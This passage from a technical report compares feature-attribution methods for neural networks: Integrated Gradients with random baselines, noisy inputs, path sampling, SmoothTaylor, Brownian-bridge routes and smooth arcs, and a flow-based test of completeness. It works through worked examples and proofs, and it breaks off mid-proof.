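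Suppose the baselines for g are scattered around (0, 0) with Gaussian noise of size σ = 0.5. From the baseline (b₁, b₂), IG gives

- x₁: 3(1 − b₁) + ½(1 − b₁)(1 + b₂)
- x₂: 1 − b₂² + ½(1 − b₂)(1 + b₁)

On average these are 3.5 and 1.25. They add up to 4.75, which is 5 minus the average output of 0.25 at the baselines.

With the fixed baseline (0, 0), x₂ scored 1.5, which is 0.25 more than with the random baseline. The difference comes from the leg between (0, 0) and the random baseline, where the term x₂² raises g by 0.25 on average. A route from (0, 0) through the random baseline to (1, 1) would include that leg and give (3.5, 1.5) again.

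*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* works out which properties survive when the baseline is random. Implementation invariance, linearity, dummy and affine scale invariance carry over as they are. Four others need new versions, all of which Expected Gradients satisfies:

- *Completeness*: the scores sum to F(x) − E[F(X′)].
- *Sensitivity*: if only feature i ever differs from the input, and E[F(X′)] ≠ F(x), then feature i gets a nonzero score.
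- *NDP*: if F is non-decreasing from every possible baseline to x, no score is negative.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping xᵢ and xⱼ never changes F, xᵢ = xⱼ, and X′ᵢ and X′ⱼ are exchangeable, then the two features get equal scores.

The proofs of completeness and NDP use the fact that IG satisfies these properties for each baseline, then average over the baselines. The proof of symmetry is different because a single baseline may have different values for the two features. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the baseline (1, 0) gives the attributions (0, 1), and the baseline (0, 1) gives (1, 0). If both baselines are equally likely, the average attributions are (½, ½).

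Two baseline values are exchangeable if swapping them leaves the joint distribution of all the features unchanged. Having the same distribution individually isn't enough. For example, the model could be (x₁ + x₂)x₃ and the input (1, 1, 1), with each feature's baseline value equally likely to be 0 or 1. If x₁'s baseline value always matches x₃'s and x₂'s is independent of both, x₁ scores 0.25 and x₂ scores 0.375. The model is symmetric in x₁ and x₂, so the difference comes entirely from correlations in the data.

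Someone also has to choose the distribution. *FRInGe* (2026) cites the view that "no information" should mean maximum entropy in the model's output, with probability spread evenly over the classes. Training photographs generally don't meet that standard, because a good classifier is confident about most of them.

Erion and colleagues designed Expected Gradients for use during training, where they penalise a network for undesirable attributions. Computing IG at each training step would be slow, and averaging it over many baselines would be slower still. For each example, they instead draw one baseline and one point on the line from it to the input, and evaluate the gradient at that point. A single draw is enough because the errors average out over many training steps.

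The evidence that random baselines give better attributions is modest. Erion and colleagues compared Expected Gradients with IG on 18 measures using synthetic data, and Expected Gradients did better on 17. Their reported p-value of 0.00007 treats the measures as independent, although the measures evaluate attributions on the same data. Most of the margins were small, such as 3.73 against 3.67. Murphy and Shrestha got mixed results with a ResNet-50 classifier on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Expected Gradients did slightly better than IG when they restored and removed highly ranked pixels, but slightly worse at placing positive scores on the object.

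Averaging over more baselines may mainly make the maps smoother. When Goh and colleagues increased the number of noise baselines from one to 20 on DenseNet121, roughness fell from 1.62 to 1.39, but the perturbation score barely improved, from 21.51 to 21.43.

### Noise added to the input

Averaging IG over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does with gradients, keeps the baseline fixed and moves the end of the line. The scores sum to

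E[F(x + ε)] − F(x′) = F_σ(x) − F(x′),

so the smoothed model replaces the real one at the input but not at the baseline.

IG for g from (0, 0) to any point (x₁, x₂) gives x₁ a score of 3x₁ + ½x₁x₂ and x₂ a score of x₂² + ½x₁x₂. The average scores over noisy copies of (1, 1) with σ = 0.5 are (3.5, 1.75), which sum to 5.25, although the output rises by only 5. This time the missing leg is the step from the noisy copy back to the input. IG's average score for that leg is (0, −0.25), the same as for the corrected version of SmoothTaylor, and adding it gives (3.5, 1.5).

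Stein's lemma shows where the extra 0.25 comes from. When the end of the line moves by ε, a point a fraction t of the way along moves by tε. The expected score is therefore

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F_tσ/∂xᵢ dt + σ² ∫₀¹ t ∂²F_tσ/∂xᵢ² dt,

where F_tσ is the model smoothed with noise of size tσ and both derivatives are taken on the original line. For x₂, the first part is 1.5 and the second is 0.25. A black pixel with a black baseline gets nothing from the first part, but it can get a score from the second if the smoothed model is curved in that pixel.

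Moving the baseline by the same ε as the input avoids the mismatch. The whole line then shifts by ε, and the average is exactly IG for the smoothed model. For g this gives (3.5, 1.5), because smoothing only adds a constant to g.

Adding noise to the input fixes one weakness of IG. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* shows that IG's scores can jump when the input barely changes. For |x₁ − x₂| with baseline (0, 0), the score for x₁ is −1 at (1, 1.01) and 1 at (1, 0.99). Averaging over noisy inputs with σ = 0.5 changes these scores to about 0.27 and 0.29. But at (1, 1), both features then score 0.28, so the scores add up to 0.56 even though the output is 0, the same as at the baseline.

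NDP fails too, because noise can move the input out of the region where the model is non-decreasing. For example, −ReLU(x − 1) is 0 all the way from the baseline x = 0 to the input x = 1, but half the noisy copies of the input lie beyond 1, where the function decreases. The average score is therefore −0.2.

Blurring the finished map may work better in practice. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compared smoothing the IG map with applying SmoothGrad to IG using 15 noisy copies. Smoothing the map located the relevant parts of the image significantly better and required much less computation. However, a blur spreads scores to neighbouring pixels even if the model ignores them, which violates the dummy axiom.

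### Random points on one line

A program can also use random numbers only to estimate IG. It draws α uniformly between 0 and 1, evaluates the gradient at x′ + α(x − x′), and multiplies it by the full difference x − x′ between input and baseline. Expected Gradients does this when there is only one possible baseline.

For g, each draw gives (3 + α, 3α), which averages to (3.5, 1.5). With 50 draws, the total has a standard error of 0.16 around 5. Fifty evenly spaced midpoints give exactly 5, because the slopes of g change linearly along this line. More draws bring the result as close to IG as we like, so the randomness comes only from how we estimate IG, which is itself deterministic.

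*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, from April 2026, also draws random points on a fixed line but uses them as baselines. For a random fraction s, it computes IG from the baseline b_s = x′ + s(x − x′) to the input x. Averaging the results over s gives a different method from IG, however many points are drawn.

The proof that this average is a weighted line integral takes three steps:

1. The distance left to travel in feature i is (1 − s)(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).
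2. A point a fraction u of the way from b_s to x lies at α = s + u(1 − s) on the original line. Changing variables from u to α divides by 1 − s, which cancels the factor from the first step. So IG from b_s is (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the integral of the slope from α = s to α = 1. (One line of the published proof starts this integral at 0 by mistake, but the next line has the correct limit.)
3. The gradient at α counts only if the random baseline comes before it, which happens with probability G(α), the cumulative distribution function of s.

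The expected score is therefore

PSIGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ G(α) ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

If s is uniform, G(α) = α, so a gradient near the input gets almost full weight, and one near the baseline gets almost none. Sampling is unnecessary, because a sum over evenly spaced points takes the same computation as ordinary IG. For smooth models, the sum's error shrinks like 1/m with m points, compared with 1/√m for random draws.

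The formula is a special case of a method from *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification* (2025), which multiplies the gradient at each point by any continuous non-negative weight. Random baselines produce only weights that rise from 0 to 1 without ever falling.

For g, uniform sampling gives

- x₁: ∫₀¹ α(3 + α) dα = 1.83
- x₂: ∫₀¹ α · 3α dα = 1

These scores sum to 2.83, which is 5 minus the average output of 2.17 along the line. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* correctly presents this as completeness for random baselines. But the baselines depend on the input, so two customers' scores would measure differences from different averages. The sum falls short of the output difference from the original baseline by E[F(b_s)] − F(x′), or 2.17.

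Doubling all the weights to 2α would make the scores complete for linear models but not in general. For g, the scores would be (3.67, 2), which sum to 5.67. Only a weight of 1 everywhere makes the scores complete for every model.

### The one-third result

The main advantage claimed for path sampling is stability. In the argument for this claim, the slope along the line is modelled as a steady signal plus white noise, so the errors at any two points are unrelated, however close they are. The variance of a score is then proportional to the integral of the squared weight. For IG that integral is 1, and for uniform path sampling it is ∫₀¹ α² dα = ⅓.

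The calculation is correct, but the lower variance doesn't make the attributions more informative in general. Multiplying every IG score by 0.577 would reduce the variance just as much. For a linear model, path sampling halves the score but cuts the standard deviation only to 58 per cent, so noise becomes about 15 per cent larger relative to the score. Path sampling helps when a feature's slope is steepest near the input. For x₂ in g, the score falls only to 67 per cent, so the relative noise drops by about 13 per cent.

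The white-noise assumption is also doubtful, because the slopes are derivatives of a single function, so their errors can't be entirely independent. With one feature, IG's score equals F(x) − F(x′) however much the slope fluctuates between x′ and x. For the rippled line h(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) from 0 to 1, IG gives 1.008 and path sampling gives 0.508. The ripple adds 0.008 to both scores, but path sampling halves the part due to the steady slope. With many features, individual scores may still be noisy, but completeness forces IG's errors to cancel in the total, which wouldn't happen if the noise were independent across features.

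The paper's experiment adds independent Gaussian noise to the gradients of three simple functions of three variables and finds variance ratios between 0.334 and 0.339. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test the assumption. A test of the method would need the gradients of a trained network.

Giving more weight to gradients near the input also brings back some of the saturation problem. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 with baseline 0, f rises only along the first half of the line. IG gives the feature the full score of 1, but path sampling gives it only 0.25.

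### SmoothTaylor on the same line

If one of SmoothTaylor's roots lies at α on the line from x′ to x, the step from it to the input is (1 − α)(x − x′). With roots spread uniformly along the line, the expected score is

STᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (1 − α) ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Path sampling with uniform baselines has the weight α where SmoothTaylor has 1 − α. The two weights add up to 1 at every point, so the two methods add up to IG. For g:

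(1.67, 0.5) + (1.83, 1) = (3.5, 1.5).

We can also see this by breaking the line at a random point. Path sampling gives the average IG score for the part after the break. The point at α comes before the break with probability 1 − α, so SmoothTaylor on the line gives the average IG score for the part before the break. SmoothTaylor's scores therefore sum to the average output along the line minus F(x′), which is 2.17 for g.

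That total is below the quantity the Taylor derivation approximates, which is F(x) minus the average output at the roots. This quantity is 2.83 here, which is also the total for path sampling. The two totals are equal for linear models, but here g curves upwards along the line, so first-order expansions from earlier points underestimate F(x).

Moving the roots onto the line makes SmoothTaylor's steps all point the same way, so they no longer cancel, and a linear model gets half its IG scores instead of zero. In the insurance example, each past claim scores 20 dollars. In the saturated example f, SmoothTaylor on the line scores 0.75 because it gives most weight to the gradients near the baseline. But these improvements depend on a fixed baseline, which SmoothTaylor was meant to avoid.

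No other distribution of the roots along the line turns SmoothTaylor into IG. If the roots have density q(α), the weight on each gradient is (1 − α)q(α). This weight equals 1 everywhere only if q(α) = 1/(1 − α), which can't be a probability density because its integral from 0 to 1 is infinite.

All the methods in the table satisfy implementation invariance, linearity and dummy. The scores are for g at (1, 1). Any Gaussian noise has σ = 0.5, and sampling on the line is uniform.

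| Construction | Scores for g | Scores sum to | Other properties kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random monotone routes, such as the Shapley value | (3.5, 1.5) | F(x) − F(x′) | Completeness and NDP; symmetry if the routes treat features alike |
| Random baselines around (0, 0) | (3.5, 1.25) | F(x) − E[F(X′)] | Completeness, symmetry and NDP in their versions for random baselines |
| IG on noisy inputs | (3.5, 1.75) | F_σ(x) − F(x′) | Symmetry |
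| Random points used to estimate IG | (3.5, 1.5) on average | F(x) − F(x′) on average | All of IG's properties, once sampling error is negligible |
| Path-sampled IG | (1.83, 1) | F(x) − average output on the line | Symmetry and NDP; completeness only relative to the random baselines |
| SmoothTaylor on the line | (1.67, 0.5) | Average output on the line − F(x′) | Symmetry and NDP |

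## Noise at every step of the path

The random routes in the previous section all had finite length, so the ordinary line integral applied to each one. Fresh noise at every step makes the route jagged, and the score can then depend on where along each step a program evaluates the gradient.

### Fifty noisy steps

Take f(x) = x² with baseline 0 and input 1. Divide the line between them into 50 equal steps and add independent Gaussian noise εₖ, with standard deviation σ = 0.1, to each of the 49 interior points. The path then visits the points Xₖ = k/50 + εₖ, with no noise at the two ends. A simple program multiplies the gradient at each point by the step that follows:

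Σₖ 2Xₖ(Xₖ₊₁ − Xₖ).

Without noise, this would give 1 − 1/50 = 0.98, slightly too little because the slope rises during each step. With noise, εₖ appears in both factors. It adds 2εₖ to the gradient and takes εₖ away from the step, so each interior point changes the total by −2σ² = −0.02 on average. The expected total is

1 − 1/50 − 2 · 49 · 0.01 = 0,

although f rises by 1. More steps make it worse, because each extra point takes away another 0.02. With 100 steps the expected total is −0.99, and with 500 it is about −9.

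The product of the gradient and −εₖ is a SmoothTaylor score, so the program has in effect added 49 SmoothTaylor scores of −0.02 to an almost correct integral.

Multiplying each gradient by the step before it has the opposite effect and gives 2 on average. The mean of the two rules uses the average of the gradients at both ends of each step. For x², each term is then

(Xₖ + Xₖ₊₁)(Xₖ₊₁ − Xₖ) = Xₖ₊₁² − Xₖ²,

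so the intermediate outputs cancel and the total is exactly 1 on every draw. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, use this both-ends rule along paths produced by image generators.

Another remedy is to keep the noisy gradients but multiply them by the straight steps of 1/50. The noise then appears only in the gradients, and the expected total is 0.98. This total approaches 1 as the steps get shorter.

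With many steps, both remedies have the same expected scores as IG for the smoothed model, so neither is complete for the original model in general. In the both-ends rule, the products of each gradient with its own noise cancel, because each is added once and subtracted once. For x³ with σ = 0.1, both remedies approach 1.03, because the smoothed model is x³ + 0.03x. Adding more points doesn't help, since neighbouring points typically stay about 0.14 apart.

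Completeness holds exactly if one integrates the gradient along each straight segment between neighbouring noisy points. The fifty segments joined end to end form a piecewise smooth path, so the usual proof applies. The errors above come from approximating the integral over each segment with one or two gradients.

The 2024 paper *Denoising Diffusion Path* builds a piecewise linear path with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. According to its abstract, the method satisfies the essential axioms. Kavak and Wachinger found that the printed algorithm averages the gradients along the path without multiplying them by the path's steps, much as SmoothGrad does. For f(x) = x with baseline 0 and input ½, it returns 1 instead of ½. They also found no guarantee that the path ends at the input. There is no official code, so the original experiments may have used a different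 calculation.

### Brownian routes

Independent noise has no continuous limit, because neighbouring points stay apart. A Brownian bridge does have one. It is the limit of a random walk whose steps get smaller as they get more frequent, tied to fixed points at both ends. A route of this kind from baseline to input is

X_t = x′ + t(x − x′) + sB_t,

where B_t is a standard Brownian bridge, independent for each feature, with variance t(1 − t). The noise is largest halfway, where its standard deviation is s/2.

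If we sample the bridge at n evenly spaced times, the noise in each step is about s/√n in size. The total length therefore grows like s√n, and the bridge itself is infinitely long. The squares of the steps, however, add up to s² in the limit. For x² from 0 to 1, this gives three different answers:

- 1 − s² with the gradient at the start of each step
- 1 with the average of the gradients at both ends
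- 1 + s² with the gradient at the end of each step

For a smooth path, these three sums would converge to the same number, the line integral. Here they do not, so the ordinary integral is undefined and one has to choose a rule.

The start-of-step rule is called the Itô integral, and the both-ends rule is the Stratonovich integral. Itô's formula for a twice differentiable model is

F(x) − F(x′) = Σᵢ ∫ ∂F/∂xᵢ dXᵢ + (s²/2) Σᵢ ∫ ∂²F/∂xᵢ² dt,

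where the first integral uses Itô's rule. Scores that consist only of those first integrals leave out the curvature term and aren't complete. For the running example g with s = 0.5, they average (3.5, 1.25), which is 0.25 less than the required 5 because x₂² curves upwards.

The Stratonovich rule restores the missing part for each feature by using the mean of the gradients at the start and end of each step. Over a step, the slope in xᵢ changes by roughly ∂²F/∂xᵢ² times the movement of xᵢ, plus changes due to the other features, which average out. Taking the mean adds half of this change to the starting slope. The score multiplies the slope by the movement of xᵢ, so the added part contains the movement squared, and these squares add up to s². The ordinary chain rule then holds, so the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′) on every draw. For g, the scores average (3.5, 1.5), as for IG.

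### The same rule in finance

*Sequential decompositions at their limit* (Junike, Stier and Christiansen, 2022) already attributes a change along a jagged route. It divides a portfolio's profit or loss among risk factors, such as exchange rates and interest rates, by splitting time into short intervals and updating the factors one after another within each. As the intervals shrink, the contributions converge, provided that the portfolio's value has two continuous derivatives in the factors.

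When the factors' random movements are correlated, the limit depends on the order of updating. Averaging over all orders divides each interaction equally between the two factors involved. For factors that move continuously, Junike and colleagues' formula is the Stratonovich integral for each factor, although they don't use that name. They also show that averaging over just one order and its reverse gives the same result if no two factors jump at the same moment. In such a pair of orders, each factor comes before every other factor half the time, as it does across all orders.

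In one of their examples, a European held a fund tracking the S&P 500 index from October 2021 to October 2022. The index fell by 17 per cent while the dollar rose by 18 per cent against the euro, so the two contributions nearly cancelled.

The market in this example actually followed its path, so a different history should give different contributions. An image never changed from a black screen into a photograph, so no single jagged path is the right one. Averaging over all of them removes the dependence on a single draw, but the result still depends on s, which somebody has to choose.

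### Replacing the jagged routes with arcs

The average over Brownian routes can be calculated without using any jagged routes. The result below follows from standard facts about Brownian bridges, and it doesn't seem to appear in the attribution literature.

The first step is to find how fast a bridge moves on average when it is at a point X at time t. It has x − X left to cover in the remaining time 1 − t, so its next step has average velocity (x − X)/(1 − t). It has covered X − x′ in time t, so its previous step had average velocity (X − x′)/t. The both-ends rule multiplies each gradient by half the step before and half the step after. In the expected score, the gradient at X is therefore multiplied by the average of the two velocities,

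v(t, X) = ½[(x − X)/(1 − t) + (X − x′)/t].

If m_t = x′ + t(x − x′) is the point on the straight line at time t, this is the same as

v(t, X) = x − x′ + (1 − 2t)/(2t(1 − t)) · (X − m_t).

*Entropy Across the Bridge* (2026) derives the same velocity for generative models. This velocity pushes the path away from the straight line in the first half and back towards it in the second.

Now take a smooth arc with the same ends,

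γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′) + s√(t(1 − t)) ξ,

where ξ holds one standard Gaussian number per feature and stays fixed for the whole arc. At any single time, the arc has the same distribution as the bridge, as *Stochastic Interpolants* (2023) points out. Differentiating γ shows that its velocity is exactly v(t, γ(t)). At each time, then, the arcs multiply the same gradients by the same velocities with the same probabilities, and integrating over time gives

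E[Stratonovich score along a bridge] = E[path-method score along an arc].

Random noise at every step thus gives the same expected attribution as an average over smooth paths with one random draw each.

Each arc is half an ellipse centred on the midpoint between baseline and input, since substituting t = (1 − cos θ)/2 turns √(t(1 − t)) into ½ sin θ. The speed along the arc is infinite at both ends when the arc is parametrized by t but finite when it is parametrized by θ, and the score doesn't depend on the speed.

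Feature i moves at most |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| + s|ξᵢ| in total along an arc, and |ξᵢ| averages about 0.8. Its expected score is therefore at most the steepest slope times (|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| + 0.8s), even though every bridge is infinitely long. By contrast, the routes with a random number of laps around the unit square had no average score, because their expected length was infinite.

### The probability flow

Diffusion models use the same replacement of jagged motion by smooth motion. Imagine a cloud of many Brownian routes, with density ρ at each point and time. The continuity equation,

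∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(vρ) = 0,

means that the density at a point changes only through what flows in and out, with v as the velocity of the flow. Points that follow v smoothly, called the probability flow, form the same cloud at every moment as points that jitter. *Simulation-free Schrödinger bridges via score and flow matching* (2023) describes how one can switch from the random version to the smooth one by setting the noise rate to zero and correcting the velocity.

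For attribution, however, the velocities must match as well as the cloud, which is why the calculation started from the average steps of the bridge. Suppose the arcs also rotate around the straight line as they travel. A round Gaussian cloud looks the same after rotation, so the densities don't change and the continuity equation still holds. But the scores change. For g with s = 0.5, one full anticlockwise turn during the trip moves about 0.26 points from x₁ to x₂.

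### Checking the result

For g, the equivalence is hard to see because IG, the arcs and the bridges all give (3.5, 1.5). The function x₁²x₂, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), separates them from IG. Its slope in x₂ is x₁², which at time t averages t² + s²t(1 − t) on both kinds of route. The movement of x₂ is independent of x₁ and has an average velocity of 1. On both kinds of route, x₂ therefore scores

∫₀¹ [t² + s²t(1 − t)] dt = 1/3 + s²/6.

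By completeness, x₁ gets the remaining 2/3 − s²/6. With s = 0.5, the expected scores are:

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Brownian bridges, Itô rule | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| Brownian bridges, Stratonovich rule | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Smooth arcs | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1 |

The scores agree on average but differ between individual draws. For x₁ in g with s = 0.5, the score from a single arc has a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.22 for a single bridge. Pairing each arc with its mirror image, which uses −ξ instead of ξ, removes this variation entirely for g. Pairing bridges the same way leaves a standard deviation of 0.07.

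Arcs also avoid the kink in max(x₁, x₂) on the diagonal, where the gradient that IG needs doesn't exist. Except at its ends, each arc lies on one side of the diagonal, depending on whether ξ₁ or ξ₂ is larger. Half the arcs give attributions of (1, 0) and half give (0, 1), so the average is (½, ½).

### What the noise changes

Applying Stein's lemma to the arcs gives the expected score of feature i for smooth models as

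(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ E[∂F/∂xᵢ(X_t)] dt + (s²/2) ∫₀¹ (1 − 2t) E[∂²F/∂xᵢ²(X_t)] dt.

The first part resembles IG, with each gradient averaged over nearby points. The second compares the curvature in the first half of the path with the curvature in the second half. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, the two parts add up to the IG score, because the choice of path cannot shift credit between features in such a model.

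As with IG on noisy inputs, the second part can give a black pixel a nonzero score even when the baseline is black. Kavak and Wachinger note that this can happen whenever a curved path moves a feature away from its baseline value and back. The score is hard to interpret here because it depends on whether the model curves more near the baseline or near the input.

The arcs also turn back whenever ξᵢ is nonzero, because feature i either starts by moving away from its input value or overshoots it before the end. The expected scores keep completeness, linearity and dummy, but NDP fails for any s above zero. For example, ReLU(x₁ − 1)·x₂ is zero everywhere between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so NDP forbids negative scores. Some arcs go beyond x₁ = 1, where the function is positive, so x₂ gets a positive score on average. Completeness requires the scores to sum to zero, so x₁ gets an equally large negative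 score.

### Diffusion in other attribution methods

Several attribution methods use diffusion or Brownian motion without integrating along a Brownian path. *Improving LLM Attributions with Randomized Path-Integration* (2024) draws its baselines from a Gaussian diffusion process, so the randomness is in where the path starts. In *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) assume that the running total of the scores behaves like Brownian motion, and use this assumption to justify a greedy search for a path that changes a few pixels at a time.

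*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) comes closer, using paths that follow the smooth flow of a generative model. Its axioms apply to a fixed path with a continuous velocity. A Brownian path has no continuous velocity, though an arc does when θ is used as time.

Kavak and Wachinger compared curved paths from two image generators with straight lines between the same ends, using three sets of photographs, two classifiers and nine measures of quality. For the diffusion model, whose paths curve more, the straight lines did significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. For the other generator, the straight lines did better in 10 and worse in 13.

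Averaging over baselines also worked better than averaging over paths. Straight lines from 16 random Gaussian baselines did better than 16 random monotone paths from a single Gaussian baseline in 40 of 48 comparisons, and worse in only one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because all 16 paths share the noise in their one baseline. The experiments didn't include Gaussian arcs, which would be easy to add because they need no generative model.

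## A formal test that separates the two families

Brownian routes have the same expected scores as smooth arcs, so randomness alone doesn't separate noise methods from path methods. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) could even be used to argue that nothing does, because it shows that SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients (IG) minimise the same loss. In this framework, each method fits a linear model to the network near the input, and the two differ only in how "near" is defined.

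### One loss for both methods

A random quantity ξ, with one component per feature, turns the input x into a nearby point x_ξ. The linear model has weights w, and the loss compares its gradient with the network's:

E‖∇_ξ F(x_ξ) − w‖².

Han and colleagues call this gradient matching. The average of a random quantity is the constant closest to it in mean square, so the best weights are w = E[∇_ξ F(x_ξ)].

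SmoothGrad sets x_ξ = x + ξ, where ξ is Gaussian noise. Changing ξ changes the input by the same amount, so ∇_ξ F is the ordinary gradient and w is the average of that gradient over noisy copies of x.

For IG with a zero baseline, x_ξ is ξ times x, with ξ uniform between 0 and 1. Raising feature i's component of ξ by 0.01 moves the feature by 0.01xᵢ. By the chain rule, feature i's component of ∇_ξ F is xᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ, and its average over ξ is the IG score. With another baseline x′, x_ξ is x′ + ξ(x − x′), and the factor xᵢ becomes xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

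The factor that gives IG its units of output comes from measuring each feature as a fraction of its distance from baseline to input, not from the loss. Han and colleagues point out that the factor disappears if the linear model is a function of x_ξ instead of ξ. Both gradients then contain the factor, so it cancels, and the best weights are the average gradient along the line.

The proof leaves the definition of IG's ξ unclear. The paper's summary of methods describes ξ as a single random number, while the appendix gives it one component per feature. The derivation requires separate components for differentiating, but they must all take the same value for sampling. Independent values would scatter the points over the whole box between baseline and input, and the scores for x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) would be (½, ⅓), which add up to ⅚ instead of 1. With equal values, the scores are (⅔, ⅓), as they should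 be for IG.

### Does a shared loss mean shared properties?

The argument that the families are the same needs three premises:

- SmoothGrad and IG minimise the same loss.
- They differ only in the distribution of ξ and in how ξ combines with the input.
- Methods that differ only in these settings have the same properties.

The first two claims are true, but the last is false, and Han and colleagues don't make it. They use the framework to explain why methods disagree, and prove that an explanation fitted to a non-linear model in one neighbourhood must fit badly in at least one other.

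But every average minimises a loss of this form. For any random list of numbers V, one per feature, E[V] minimises E‖V − w‖² over w. Path-sampled IG, which weights each gradient by its position α on the line, also passes the test, with V = α(x − x′) ⊙ ∇F. Its scores for the running example g add up to 2.83, while IG's add up to 5. Averages of gradients share implementation invariance, linearity and dummy, as long as the points and multipliers don't depend on the model. Whether they satisfy completeness depends on which points and multipliers they use.

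The paper's experiments show the split. On a linear regression predicting life expectancy, SmoothGrad returned the model's weights, while IG returned the weights multiplied by the inputs. Han and colleagues count this against IG because they want an explanation to recover the model whenever the model is simple enough. For continuous data, they recommend SmoothGrad or IG without the input factor.

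Neither answer is wrong. In the insurance example, each past claim adds 40 dollars to the premium. For a customer with three claims, SmoothGrad returns 40, the amount one claim adds, and IG with a baseline of no claims returns 120, the amount all three add. Removing IG's factor of 3, the input minus the baseline, turns 120 into 40, which recovers the model's coefficient but breaks completeness.

In another experiment, they altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the output of a small neural network changed. IG was among the best methods when they set the features to zero, but when they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. So the two families still differ in practice, even though they share a loss.

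### Attributions as flows

To find a formal difference, it helps to write every linear method in this report as a weighted integral of partial derivatives:

Aᵢ(F) = ∫ wᵢ(z) ∂F/∂xᵢ(z) dz.

The weights may depend on the input and the baseline but not on F. (If they sit on a line or curve, the integral runs along it.) At each point z, the n weights form an arrow:

| Method | Weight of feature i | Where the arrows point |
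|---|---|---|
| IG | xᵢ − x′ᵢ, spread evenly along the line | From baseline to input |
| SmoothGrad | p(z − x), the noise density | In the direction (1, …, 1) |
| Gaussian SmoothTaylor | (xᵢ − zᵢ) p(z − x) | Towards the input |

We can read the arrows as a flow. Integrating by parts moves the derivative from F to the weights, so the scores add up to

Σᵢ Aᵢ(F) = −∫ F(z) div w(z) dz,

where the divergence, div w, is positive where flow appears and negative where it disappears. Completeness requires this total to equal F(x) − F(x′) for every F. That happens only if one unit of flow appears at the baseline, one unit disappears at the input, and none appears or disappears anywhere else.

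Averages over paths of bounded length satisfy this condition, because each path carries its share of the flow from x′ to x. Conversely, if a method satisfies both this condition and non-decreasing positivity (NDP), then by the repaired theorem its flow must be an average over monotone paths.

SmoothGrad's flow starts on one side of the input and ends on the other. With one feature and σ = 0.5, SmoothGrad's score is about 0.8 times the difference between a weighted average of the outputs at points above x and the matching average below x. The output at x itself has zero weight. For F(x) = x, the two averages differ by 1.25, which gives the correct slope of 1.

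SmoothTaylor's arrows all point at x, so it looks more like a path method. But its flow never arrives at a single point. It appears at distances beyond σ√n from the input and drains away over the whole region inside. The total is

E[F(x + ε)(n − ‖ε‖²/σ²)],

which compares outputs at nearby points with outputs further away. For g with σ = 0.5 it gives −0.5, in agreement with the expected scores of (0, −0.5).

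Averaging gradients can satisfy the flow condition in one special case, when every feature changes by the same amount c. The line from baseline to input then runs in the direction (1, …, 1), like SmoothGrad's arrows, and spreading a total weight of c evenly along it gives IG. For g, c = 1, so IG is the average gradient along the diagonal, (3.5, 1.5). Gaussian noise around the input never fits this case, because it spreads its weight over a region instead of along a line.

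### The spike test

A simple experiment checks whether a full unit of flow disappears at the input. Add a narrow spike to the model,

s(z) = max(0, 1 − ‖z − x‖/r),

which has height 1 at x and falls to 0 at distance r. The output at the input rises by 1, and the output at any baseline further away than r stays the same. The scores of a complete method must therefore add up to 1 more than before.

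For a linear method, the change equals the total score of the spike alone, so the test does not require the network. In the table, x = (1, 1), the baseline is (0, 0), r = 0.1, and any Gaussian noise has σ = 0.5. Sampling on the line is uniform.

| Method | Change in expected total | Limit as the spike narrows |
|---|---|---|
| IG, Shapley value | 1 | 1 |
| IG with random baselines around (0, 0) | 0.9999 | 1 |
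| Path-sampled IG | 0.965 | 1 |
| SmoothTaylor on the line | 0.035 | 0 |
| Gaussian SmoothTaylor | 0.013 | 0 |
| IG on noisy inputs | 0.007 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0 | 0 |

For g, the spike raises IG's scores from (3.5, 1.5) to (4, 2). SmoothGrad's expected scores stay at (4, 3) because the slopes on opposite sides of the spike cancel. With SmoothTaylor, each root inside the spike adds ‖ε‖/r to the total, so the contributions don't cancel, but only 2 per cent of the roots land there.

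The test depends much more on where the flow ends than on where it starts. Path-sampled IG passes in the limit because all its paths end at x, although its random baselines keep it from accounting for the full change from (0, 0). IG on noisy inputs fails because its paths end at scattered points, even though it uses only path integrals.

Anyone running the test on real code has to make the spike wide enough for the method's steps. IG gives the spike a total of 1.13 with 50 evenly spaced midpoints and 0.99 with 500.

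Completeness is a claim about every model, so one exception refutes it, even if no sensible network has such a spike. A simpler model may not show the difference. For 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), SmoothGrad and IG both return (2, 1). Failing the test doesn't mean that SmoothGrad is malfunctioning, since it adds noise so that details this fine won't affect the map.

### SmoothTaylor with any roots

SmoothTaylor's roots need not be Gaussian, and Goh and colleagues argue that it therefore "defines an algorithm class of its own". The following argument, which doesn't seem to appear in the attribution literature, shows that no distribution of roots would make the scores complete, even one concentrated very close to the input.

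Let ν be any weighting of the roots, chosen without looking at F. The weights may be negative, but their absolute values must add up to a finite mass M. (For a probability distribution, M = 1.) The method is

STᵢ(F) = ∫ (xᵢ − zᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ(z) dν(z).

Suppose the method's scores are complete relative to some baseline X′, fixed or random, meaning they always add up to F(x) − E[F(X′)]. The claim is that X′ must be the input itself.

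Choose a distance δ and a number L, and write d for the distance from z to x. The proof uses this test function:
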